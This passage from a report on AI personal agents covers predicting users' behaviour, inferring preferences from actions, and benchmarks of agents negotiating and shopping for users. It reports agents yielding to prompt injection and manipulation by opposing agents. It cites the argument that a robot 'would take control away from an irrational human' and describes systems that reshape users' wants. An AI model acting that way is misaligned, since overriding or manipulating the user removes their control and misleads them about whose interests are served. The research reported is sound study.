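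Wang and colleagues also compared older and newer models on a study of how American Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them. They chose this study because a person's party should help predict their answers. Between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4, the average error in the group results fell by almost half, from 44.8 to 23.3 points, but the correlation with individuals' answers rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. Between two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, the group error also fell, but the individual correlation fell slightly too, from 0.195 to 0.187.

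The choice of model makes some difference. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8% of answers when given interviews and surveys, while Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, matched 69.0% with the same information. Giving Opus 5.5 interviews and surveys instead of demographic details raised its score by 12.4 points, more than three times the gap between the two models.

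Researchers have also tried *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a particular kind of data. Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 people's answers and got 69.61%, slightly less than without the training. Peng and colleagues had no more success fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 data. Park and colleagues, however, used fine-tuning to raise Qwen's score from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Opus 5.5's.

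The results probably differ because Park and colleagues trained Qwen on other people's answers to the same questions it had to predict, while the twins in the mega-study answered questions that weren't in their training data. Fine-tuning on the target questions also needed good personal data to work, since the model scored only 62.2% with demographic details alone. A travel company could train a model this way for common decisions, such as which seat people choose, because it has records of many customers making them. It would have much less data for an unusual decision that Ana has to make.

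### Centaur

Centaur is the best-known attempt to train a general model of human behaviour. Binz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) made it by fine-tuning Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, they trained it on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Wang and colleagues cite Centaur as evidence that specialised training can improve predictions for new participants and new experiments.

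Peng and colleagues tested whether Centaur would also make better digital twins. In their 19 studies, it was more accurate than the original Llama model but did worse than GPT-4.1. Adding a summary of each person's earlier answers improved the correlation across people between Centaur's predictions and their actual answers, as it did for Llama.

The test was quite different from Centaur's training, so this doesn't refute the original results. Peng and colleagues note that Centaur had learned to answer one question at a time, whereas their surveys asked several at once, and that it had no training in using a description of a person. Its training data record each person's successive choices in an experiment. Learning from them is closer to predicting Ana's seat on her next flight from the seats she chose before than to predicting her view of hiring algorithms from a personality test. Still,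 the result suggests that success at the first kind of prediction may not carry over to the second.

Zhang and Ma caution that people and models can arrive at the same answer in different ways, so agreement on familiar questions doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones. This matters less for an agent that only has to predict routine choices.

### How much personal data is enough?

More data about a person improves predictions, but the gains soon become smaller. Park and colleagues' twins matched 69.4% of answers when given the full interview and 60.4% when given demographic details instead. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, the twins still matched 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview provided about three quarters of the benefit. Twins given bullet-point summaries of the interviews matched 68.7%.

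The relevance of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma had models predict people's answers to a personality test from different parts of their survey records. The parts most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the full record, and sometimes better. Wang and colleagues found that replacing a few facts about a person with a longer description improved some models' group forecasts and worsened others'.

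Relevance may also explain much of the difference between the two largest studies. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a social survey from an interview about people's lives and from their other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues used personality tests and classic experiments to predict opinions on topics as varied as luxury goods and online privacy. The comparison isn't exact, because the studies also used different models and measures, but it fits what Zhang and Ma found.

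The personal data in the mega-study may have contained too little information about the new questions. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional prediction program that combines many small decision trees. Unlike the twins, XGBoost could learn from other participants' answers to each question. Even with answers from 650 people and the full personal data, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

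By this measure, the twins did rather well. XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match their correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy, while the twins needed none. A better model might find information in a person's record that XGBoost missed. But if the record contains little relevant to a question, a better model can't help much, and the agent would learn more by asking the person.

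### From answers to actions

What people say in a survey may differ from what they do when money is at stake, so Park and colleagues tested predictions of people's choices in five economic games in which participants could earn real money. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with another. They converted all choices to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the predictions were from people's decisions.

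Rich personal data didn't help. Twins given interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for those given only demographic details. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people chose again two weeks later, their answers differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so people differed from one another in stable ways that a better model might have predicted. The twins' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money. Fine-tuning Qwen reduced the error to 0.24, but the model did this by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone, like program A in the tram example.

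Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is involved. Five games are a narrow test, and few of Ana's daily decisions involve dividing money with strangers. Still, the twins that best predicted people's attitudes were no better than the others at predicting what people did in the games.

Shopping is closer to what a personal agent would do. Toubia and colleagues asked participants whether they would buy each of 40 products at randomly chosen prices, and asked their twins the same questions. Like people, the twins were generally less likely to say they would buy a product as its price rose, but their responses to free products were strange. This was a survey rather than a real shop. The published comparison covers average demand, so it doesn't show whether a twin can predict which products its own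 counterpart would buy.

Online shops also record what people do. Researchers can test a model on these records by giving it the pages and clicks from the first part of a visit and having it predict the next click. Wang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues (2025) in which fine-tuning on observed behaviour improved predictions of later actions. Park and colleagues cite evidence that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use can predict their later behaviour accurately and with well-calibrated confidence. They suggest adding such records to interviews and surveys.

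As with surveys, a high score for predicting clicks means little unless it beats the scores of a simple guess and of the same model without the shopper's history. Many clicks are easy to predict without knowing the shopper, since someone who has just opened the basket will often go to the checkout. The next click is also easier to predict than the purchase, because the pages a shopper has already opened limit what they are likely to click next. Even if a model correctly predicted that Ana would book the hotel in the old town, she might be better off in the quiet one near the venue.

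## Why is predicting behaviour not the same as knowing what someone needs?

An agent can correctly predict that Ana will book the old-town hotel again without knowing why. She may love the roof terrace, or she may fall for the photographs every time and regret the booking after a noisy night. The agent should repeat the booking only if she loves the terrace.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

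*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the main technical method for inferring what people want from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a *reward function*, which scores each outcome. In the inverse version, a program observes someone's actions and looks for the reward function that would explain them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this definition to Ng and Russell (2000).

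The program needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that they usually pick the option they value more but make random mistakes, so that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Suppose the program considers only two possibilities, that Ana values the old-town hotel one point more than the quiet one or that she values it one point less. She would book it 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, so each booking multiplies the odds that she prefers it by about 2.7. If the odds start even, they reach about 7 to 1 after two bookings and about 22,000 to 1 after ten.

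That works if her mistakes are random. If she forgets about the noise every time, each new booking makes the program more confident in the wrong answer.

Researchers still build on this approach. *MindZero* (2026) describes a system that infers a user's current beliefs and goals from all their actions so far, and considers its own uncertainty when choosing how to help. According to the paper, the exact calculation can be infeasible because there are infinitely many possible goals.

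### Dessert every night

Suppose Ben orders dessert with his dinner every night. Here are two explanations:

| | Ben likes dessert and chooses well | Ben wants to eat less sugar and gives in |
|---|---|---|
| What he values | Dessert | Less sugar |
| How he chooses | He picks what he values most | He picks what tempts him most |
| Prediction for tonight | Dessert | Dessert |
| What an agent should do | Add dessert to the order | Leave dessert out |

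If the agent starts out 70% sure that Ben simply likes dessert, it will still be 70% sure after a hundred nights, because both explanations fit every order equally well. It can predict his orders perfectly and still have a 30% chance of working against him. Under the rule for acting or asking, if a question costs $0.50, the agent should add the dessert without asking only if a mistake would cost less than about $1.67. The agent therefore can't use its accuracy at predicting behaviour, even if perfect, as the value of *p*, the chance that he would approve.

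### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour in every possible situation is the *policy* π, so

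*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π, and can't work out the planner *p* and the reward function *R* from it without further assumptions. Any reward function fits the behaviour exactly when paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. More observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that an agent with no other information can't guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss.

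Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. At least three absurd explanations of Ben's orders turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- Ben wants nothing, and ordering dessert is just what he does.
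- Ben wants only to do whatever he in fact does, and he does it perfectly.
- Ben wants to avoid doing whatever he in fact does, and he fails every time.

A program for any of these explanations needs only a description of his behaviour and a few extra instructions. Every explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so no program for one can be much shorter than the others.

If "Ben wants dessert and picks the best option" fits Ben's behaviour, so does "Ben hates dessert and picks the worst option". A program can turn the first explanation into the second by adding two minus signs, so the second isn't much longer. But if the first is true, an agent that relied on the second would do the opposite of what Ben wants.

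A less certain part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. They support this with informal arguments, and it could be wrong. If brains contain something like goals and habitual errors, the sensible explanation might also be the shortest description of what people do. But even then, simplicity would not distinguish it from the reversed explanation, in which the person wants the opposite and consistently acts against those wants.

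*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that if two theories make identical predictions for all time, physicists can use either one. An agent deciding whether to order Ben's dessert can't treat its two explanations as interchangeable, because it acts on what he wants and not only on what he will do.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from psychology in *The Inversion Problem*. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. It keeps milk in stock and sends samples of new foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and has coped by buying only a few small bags. The pantry is meant to learn the owner's preferences, but it learns only what they will eat, so when the bags run out quickly, it gradually replaces them with more and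 larger ones.

Researchers call inferring what someone needs from what they do an *inversion problem*, because the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't measure and that has to be worked out backwards from behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander needs the physics of sound in water to convert an echo's return time into a distance. Converting clicks and purchases into preferences likewise requires a psychological theory, although they seem to show preferences directly. More data improve predictions of behaviour but don't supply that theory.

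The pantry is fictional, but Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, the algorithm that orders the posts in a user's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. Both patterns remained after the researchers accounted for how interesting users found the posts, and users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show the same patterns, probably because people think more carefully before adding a friend than before clicking on a post. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure also seemed to increase the bias.

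The comparison suggests giving more weight to deliberate behaviour than to automatic behaviour. A personal agent might learn more from the hotels Ana compared for an hour than from those she tapped on while waiting for a bus. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that this reduces the bias without removing it, because even a careful choice can be a mistake. They know of no formal method that combines psychology and machine learning to correct for this.

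### Making assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People infer one another's preferences all the time and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that an agent needs some of them too.

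Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for temptation when it infers what people want. It assumes that people may give too much weight to immediate outcomes, so that an outcome *d* days away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* is the strength of the effect. If *k* = 1, and dessert gives Ben 6 points of pleasure at once but takes away 10 the next day, then at the table it is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1 point to him, so he orders it. A week earlier, it was worth 6/8 − 10/9, or about −0.4 points, so he planned to skip it. A program that didn't allow for temptation would conclude from his order that the pleasure outweighs the loss.

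In one of their examples, a simulated person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard program infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Their program gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café but is tempted by the doughnut shop on the way. That is only slightly better than even, and it depends on the program's estimate of how likely random mistakes are.

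We can sometimes learn more about what someone wants from the route they take than from where they eat. Someone who takes a long detour around a doughnut shop probably expects to give in if they pass it. Evans and colleagues showed similar routes to 120 people who had already seen evidence that the person taking them preferred a café. These participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Mistakes can also reveal preferences that perfect choices would not. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would stay away from a hole whichever reward they preferred, while an overoptimistic one risks falling in to reach the reward they value more.

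Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from data. They simulated people moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Some of these people chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A program inferred what each one wanted, and the researchers measured how much of the possible reward it could then earn on that person's behalf. They also tested how well it predicted the person's moves on new maps. These are the results for a simulated person who, like Ben, plans to resist temptation but gives in:

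| How the program modelled the person | Reward earned for the person | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best option | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Usually chooses well, with random mistakes | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Biases learned from tasks with known goals | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Biases learned, starting from near-rational choice | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Biases learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 71.1% |

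The version without a starting assumption predicted the person's behaviour best but barely helped them. It found a combination of wants and errors that reproduced the person's moves, but the wants were wrong. Assuming that people are roughly rational was enough to raise the reward from 2.6% to 87.5%.

Learning the biases clearly helped on average. Across all the simulated people, the two methods that did so with some help earned 89.5% and 86.4% of the possible reward, compared with 67.0% for assuming perfect choices and 79.7% for assuming random mistakes. But the neural network that learned the biases was imprecise. For a person who chose perfectly, an exact model earned 98.1%, about 11 points more than the learned ones, though it earned only 8.7% when the person also made random mistakes. These tests used small simulated worlds, where the researchers could check the inferred goals because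 they had written the real ones themselves, but nobody can look up Ben's goals.

Language models may have learned many of the assumptions people share, since people often write about why someone did something, but the evidence is limited. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) had GPT-4o infer characters' unstated mental states from their actions in two invented settings. Its inferences about beliefs in one setting predicted those in the other, with a correlation of 0.78, but this didn't hold reliably for other mental states. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may be more consistent.

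### Letting the person teach the agent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent learn by interacting with the person instead of only watching. In their *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot assigns a probability to each thing the human might want and updates these probabilities as they play. Because they share the reward, both can gain when the human teaches the robot what earns it.

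In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human makes two items first, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would infer from this that she mainly wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

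People sometimes make a choice to teach a program what they want, and a program that assumed they were doing what was best for them at that moment would misread it. Ben, for example, might skip a dessert he wouldn't have minded so that his agent learns to stop ordering it. In simulations with 500 sets of preferences, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that just earned the most reward.

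The approach makes asking part of the agent's job, which responds to the finding that agents fill in personal details without asking. But the agent must still assume something about how a person's actions relate to what they want. In simulations, robots did best when they expected the human to be fairly rational, and worse when they expected perfect or random choices. The theory also assumes that the human knows exactly what she wants, that this never changes, and that both players have agreed on a strategy in advance, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the requirement that the human be rational and solved larger problems, but they still assumed that the human fully knows the goal.

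### When people haven't made up their minds

People may not know what they want. Psychologists such as Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic have argued that people partly construct their preferences while they are choosing. They found that people offered two bets often choose the one with the better chance of winning, yet put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. If people's answers depend on how they are asked, they may not have a settled preference.

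Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risky choices, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also change what people say about their values.

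People still have preferences. Depending on how an app presents the options, Ana might be willing to pay anything from €140 to €180 of her own money for a quiet room. An agent can tell that €100 is fine and €300 is too much. But between €140 and €180, its choice of which hotel to show first may help create the preference it then records.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking people what they want when they have time to think. They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more, though they doubt that anyone can measure "true preferences (whatever that may even mean)". Such surveys cost more than counting clicks, so they suggest using small surveys to interpret large datasets. A survey might show that 50-year-olds regret eating a lot of Doritos while teenage athletes don't mind. That would help a pantry company more than it would help Ben, whose agent can ask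 him directly, since accurate forecasts for a group can be poor forecasts for its members.

His answer will be useful but not final. He may say on Sunday morning that he wants to cut down on sugar because that answer sounds responsible, then enjoy every dessert during the week. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that quick, habitual choices are sometimes better than careful ones, especially in familiar situations. Treating the Sunday answer as what he really wants is therefore another normative assumption. It is reasonable for Ben's diet, but less so for whether he enjoys a film.

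### Why ordinary inference still works

The theorem shows that an agent can't infer what people want from their behaviour without making assumptions, but many of the assumptions it needs are hardly controversial. One is that people are more likely to pursue what they want than to avoid it, which rules out the reversed explanations. Another is that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a statement such as "I'm trying to eat less sugar" as more behaviour, so Ben could in principle say it because he wants the opposite, but an agent that took him at his word would seldom be wrong.

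An agent also doesn't need the complete explanation, only enough to choose an action. Whether Ben buys milk because he loves it or because his children do, he'll want more when it runs out. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the pantry should restock fruit and vegetables as usual and consider several possible motives only for the Doritos. They give web search as an example of a useful partial correction. People tend to click on the top results even when better ones appear further down, and search engines improved once engineers allowed for this, although the engineers were far from knowing everything a searcher had in mind.

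When it matters which explanation is right, an agent can look for situations in which the explanations lead to different predictions. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (2017) recommends judging an inferred quantity by whether it leads to good predictions in many different situations, including after someone deliberately changes the situation. With Ben's permission, his agent could hide the dessert menu for a week. If he goes looking for it, he probably likes dessert, and if he is relieved, he probably wanted to stop eating it. An absurd explanation could still fit both results, but the agent can ignore it when choosing Ben's dinner.

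### Wishes or interests?

An agent that knew exactly what Ben wanted might still not know what he needed. When his wants and needs differ, people disagree about which the agent should follow.

One view is that the agent should follow Ben's wishes. Zuckerberg's position that people should decide what matters in their own lives supports this view, as does the usual standard for medical surrogates, who are supposed to choose as the patient would have. An agent also has better evidence about Ben's wishes than about his interests, because he can correct it when it gets his wishes wrong but may never find out if it withholds something for his own good.

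The opposing view starts from the fact that people's choices often defeat their own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an argument by Milli and colleagues that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences shouldn't always obey that person's orders. They draw the uncomfortable conclusion that the robot that served those preferences best "would take control away from an irrational human". The less rational an agent thinks a person is, the more reason it has to overrule them.

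The agent might also change what Ben wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the product. If the agent counts Ben's new wishes as possibly his real ones, steering him towards something easy to provide may help it do better by its own measure. His later satisfaction would then be poor evidence that it had served him well.

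Separating Ben's passing impulses from his considered wishes resolves some of the disagreement. If he asked the agent to leave out dessert, it follows his wishes by doing so, just as the pantry would have if it had kept buying small bags. The conflict is real when Ben has thought it over, knows that his doctor disapproves, and still wants dessert every night. The case for following his wishes seems stronger here, because how much a person's pleasure should count against their health is partly for them to decide, and the agent could easily be wrong about his interests. It could tell him once what it knows about the risk and then order the dessert.

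Rules that people set for themselves in advance are harder to judge. Suppose Ben tells his agent on Sunday to refuse any dessert unless he has given a day's notice. On Tuesday he gets a promotion and wants to celebrate with a cake. If the agent refuses, it follows a rule he made for moments of temptation, though he may not have had a promotion in mind. But he can probably think of a good reason for dessert every night, so if the agent gives in whenever he has one, the rule won't protect him for long.

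## How good are the choices agents make on a person's behalf?

An agent that knows exactly what its user wants can still choose badly, because it often has to get what the user wants from someone whose interests differ. Suppose Ana wants a particular second-hand bicycle and would pay at most €200 for it. Her agent has to get the seller to lower the price, even though it doesn't have to work out her preferences or predict what she'll do.

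### Negotiating for a user whose wishes are known

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests this ability separately by telling the agent at the start what its user values. The agent then negotiates with another agent representing someone else, in one of two settings.

In the calendar setting, the agent manages one day of the user's calendar and answers a meeting request. It is given a score from 0 to 1 for how much the user likes each time slot. The other agent's scores are reversed, so the best slot for one side is the worst for the other. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the first slot requested always has a conflict. In the marketplace setting, the agent buys a single product. The buyer's private maximum price is higher than the seller's private minimum, so a deal is possible, but the seller's opening price is always above the buyer's maximum.

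*Outcome optimality* measures how much of the available value the agent secures for its user. For a purchase, it works out as

outcome optimality = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

If the bicycle's owner would accept €120 and Ana's agent agrees to pay €188, the agent has saved her €12 out of a possible €80 and scores (200 − 188)/(200 − 120) = 0.15. We might expect two evenly matched bargainers to end up near 0.5, so an agent can do its job well without scoring close to 1. At 0, Ana pays €200, the most she was willing to pay, and is no better off than if she hadn't bought the bicycle.

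*Due diligence* measures the agent's process. At each decision point, Microsoft compares the agent's action with what a fixed program would do. The program gathers the relevant information, opens with a proposal that favours the user, and concedes only when it has run out of better options. An agent that matches the program at three of four points scores 0.75. This helps separate skill from luck, since an agent that accepts the first offer will do well whenever that offer happens to be good.

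Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against an opponent running on Gemini 3 Flash. The agents closed nearly every deal, but in the marketplace all four had outcome scores at or near zero, meaning their users gained almost nothing from the purchases. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both measures in 95% of the marketplace tasks, a combination Microsoft calls *negligent*. The other three were *ineffective* in roughly 90% of tasks, following a reasonable process but still getting a poor price.

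A stronger opponent can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash also did badly against a seller running the same model at a lower reasoning setting. The seller always named the first price, which may have raised the offers that followed. The standard for due diligence may also be too easy to meet, since an agent counts as diligent if it matches the program only half the time, and the program isn't necessarily a good negotiator.

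The agents did much better with calendars. Microsoft rated GPT-4.1 *robust* in 63% of the calendar tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 90%. The rating required only that both scores be 0.5 or above, so "robust" is probably best read as acceptable. Agents may do better with calendars because they can see which free slot their user likes best, whereas a buyer never learns how low the seller would go. Microsoft also reports that calendar outcomes were below the midpoint on average, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's result. If 90% of Gemini's scores were at least 0.5, its average was at least 0.45, so either most of its robust outcomes were barely above the threshold or the two findings cover different models or instructions.

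Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 improved the most, by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace, while GPT-4.1 hardly improved. On Ana's bicycle, a gain of 0.12 would be worth €9.60.

Microsoft also had some of the opposing agents try to manipulate the outcome. It reports that users' agents were vulnerable to appeals to authority, claims about what everyone else does, warnings of a loss, and prompt injection (instructions to the agent hidden in ordinary text). In the calendar tests, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused such requests with any regularity, and the other three agents accepted much worse times than usual. Agents refused more often in the marketplace, but when they did negotiate, their results were about as poor as with honest sellers.

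The benchmark treats every opponent alike, which Microsoft acknowledges is unrealistic. For example, Ana might be happy to give a senior colleague the slot he prefers. An agent that insisted on her favourite slot would embarrass her but still score well on the benchmark.

### First offers, long lists and the top row

An agent can compare far more sellers than a person would have the patience for, so it might make up for weak bargaining by shopping around. Microsoft tested this in an earlier simulation, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where agents order meals or hire contractors for simulated customers. Each customer asks for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. If the order meets every condition, the customer gains twice the usual price of the items, minus what they paid. Otherwise, they lose what they paid. For example, if a customer wants outdoor seating and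 a plate that usually costs $11, and the agent pays $10 for the plate, the customer gains $12 if the restaurant has outdoor seating and loses $10 if it doesn't.

With an ordinary search function, the leading companies' models did better than choosing at random, or choosing the cheapest, from the restaurants that served the dishes. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

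Agents made worse choices when they had more search results to choose from. In one set of restaurant tasks, raising the number of results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. The researchers suspect that longer lists lead agents to talk to unsuitable businesses and accept their offers because those offers came early. In its later article, Microsoft says that agents in this marketplace took the first proposal up to 93% of the time without exploring alternatives, although waiting for a second offer would have had very little downside.

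A product's position on the page also affects whether agents buy it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked agents to choose one for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, number of reviews and labels. All the models they analysed favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two.

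If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the one at the top left about 37% of the time and the one at the bottom right about 4%, while an unbiased agent would pick each 12.5% of the time. The GPT-4.1 figures follow from the researchers' statistical model, in which the chance of choosing a product is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its estimated appeal. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 to a product's appeal and the first column adds 1.122. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

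People favour the top of a page too, so this alone doesn't make agents worse shoppers. But the agents also made less excusable mistakes. When products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 points higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. They erred less when the differences were larger, and the newer models in the study almost always followed an explicit budget, colour or brand. An agent would probably do better with clear instructions from Ana than with a request for "a good stapler".

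Sellers can take advantage of these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite a product's description, using data on competitors' sales. In a quarter of the experiments, a single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites research by Cherep and colleagues in which agents were more susceptible than people to nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented.

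An update to the model can have a similar effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model went from tending to pick from the bottom row to tending to pick from the top, and its purchases shifted substantially between products. Anyone whose agent ran on it could have started getting different products even though their own preferences hadn't changed.

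### What is a harbour view worth?

Many choices have no correct answer but still show how an agent weighs one thing against another. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three models 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differed in view, floor, price and several extras, and the model had to decide for a user who relied on it for all decisions. From these choices, the researchers estimated the value of each feature, meaning the price increase that would exactly offset the feature's effect on the model's choices. They compared these values with those from an earlier study of human guests.

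| Feature, in HK$ per night | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Use of a smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |

The human guests gave the most weight to the view, while all three models gave the most to the club. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model, came closest to the human values on most features, but it valued free cancellation more than three times as much as people did. That could suit Ana, because paying for a refundable room makes sense when the agent may have misunderstood her. The human values are averages from one study, so they aren't necessarily right for any particular guest. But an agent that has no information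 about its user's tastes will apply its own, which vary a lot from one model to another.

Part of the club's appeal came from its description, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers left out the description, the club's value to Llama fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A hotel could therefore make a feature more attractive to agents just by writing more about it.

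A sentence about the user changed the choices much more. When the prompt described a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room, and the other two did so more than 95% of the time. This is defensible, since any difference in price was at least HK$400. For a business traveller whose company paid for everything and who wanted the most comfortable stay possible, Gemini's estimated value for the club rose to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The researchers calculate a feature's value by dividing its effect on the choice by the effect of price, so a value this high means that price had almost no effect.

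Gemini had followed the description literally. Ana's university also pays for her hotel, but only up to €150 a night, so an agent with the note "work trip, university pays" might spend far more than she can claim back.

The models also drew strong conclusions from little history. After three examples in which the user had taken the more expensive room, they valued club access 6 to 10 times as much as before. Three bookings are weak evidence, since Ana may have paid more only because the cheap rooms had sold out. Combining information sometimes helped. Llama's values were more plausible when it was given both the student description and three cheap choices than when it was given the description alone, which had made it prefer rooms without club access.

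### Popular choices and narrower ones

An agent can make choices that are each sensible but add up to something the user wouldn't have chosen. Suppose that when Ana eats out, she has Italian food six times in ten, Thai three times and Ethiopian once. An agent predicting each dinner will be most accurate if it always picks Italian, which is right 60% of the time. If it guessed at random in the same proportions as her choices, it would be right only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). But if the more accurate agent chose her restaurants, Ana would never have Thai or Ethiopian food, which she chooses four times in ten.

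In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of narrowing in data from 1,000 American Facebook users. They showed GPT-4o pairs of pages that a user followed and had it pick one from each pair. One version of the agent had no information about the user. The other had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a profile GPT-4o had written from their status updates. For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

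Both agents slightly favoured popular pages, by 0.21 standard deviations for the agent without personal data and 0.08 for the personalised one. Personalisation therefore made users' choices less like everyone else's, but it also narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21. Users followed both pages in every pair, so no single pick was wrong, and the loss appears only across many picks.

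In a second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and agents made the same number of choices for them. The agent without personal data made more conventional choices than the participants did, by 2.2 standard deviations. The personalised agent, which had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, chose less popular items than the person did, by 0.74 standard deviations. A profile may emphasise whatever is unusual about someone, so the agent could have given too much weight to their odder interests. The personalised agent's choices were again less varied than those of the agent without personal data.

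The fear that agents will push everyone towards the same bestsellers therefore applies mainly to agents that know little about their users. An agent that knows Ana well might instead make choices that exaggerate her preferences. Whether she would mind probably depends on what it is choosing, since many people want variety in their reading but few want it in their toilet paper.

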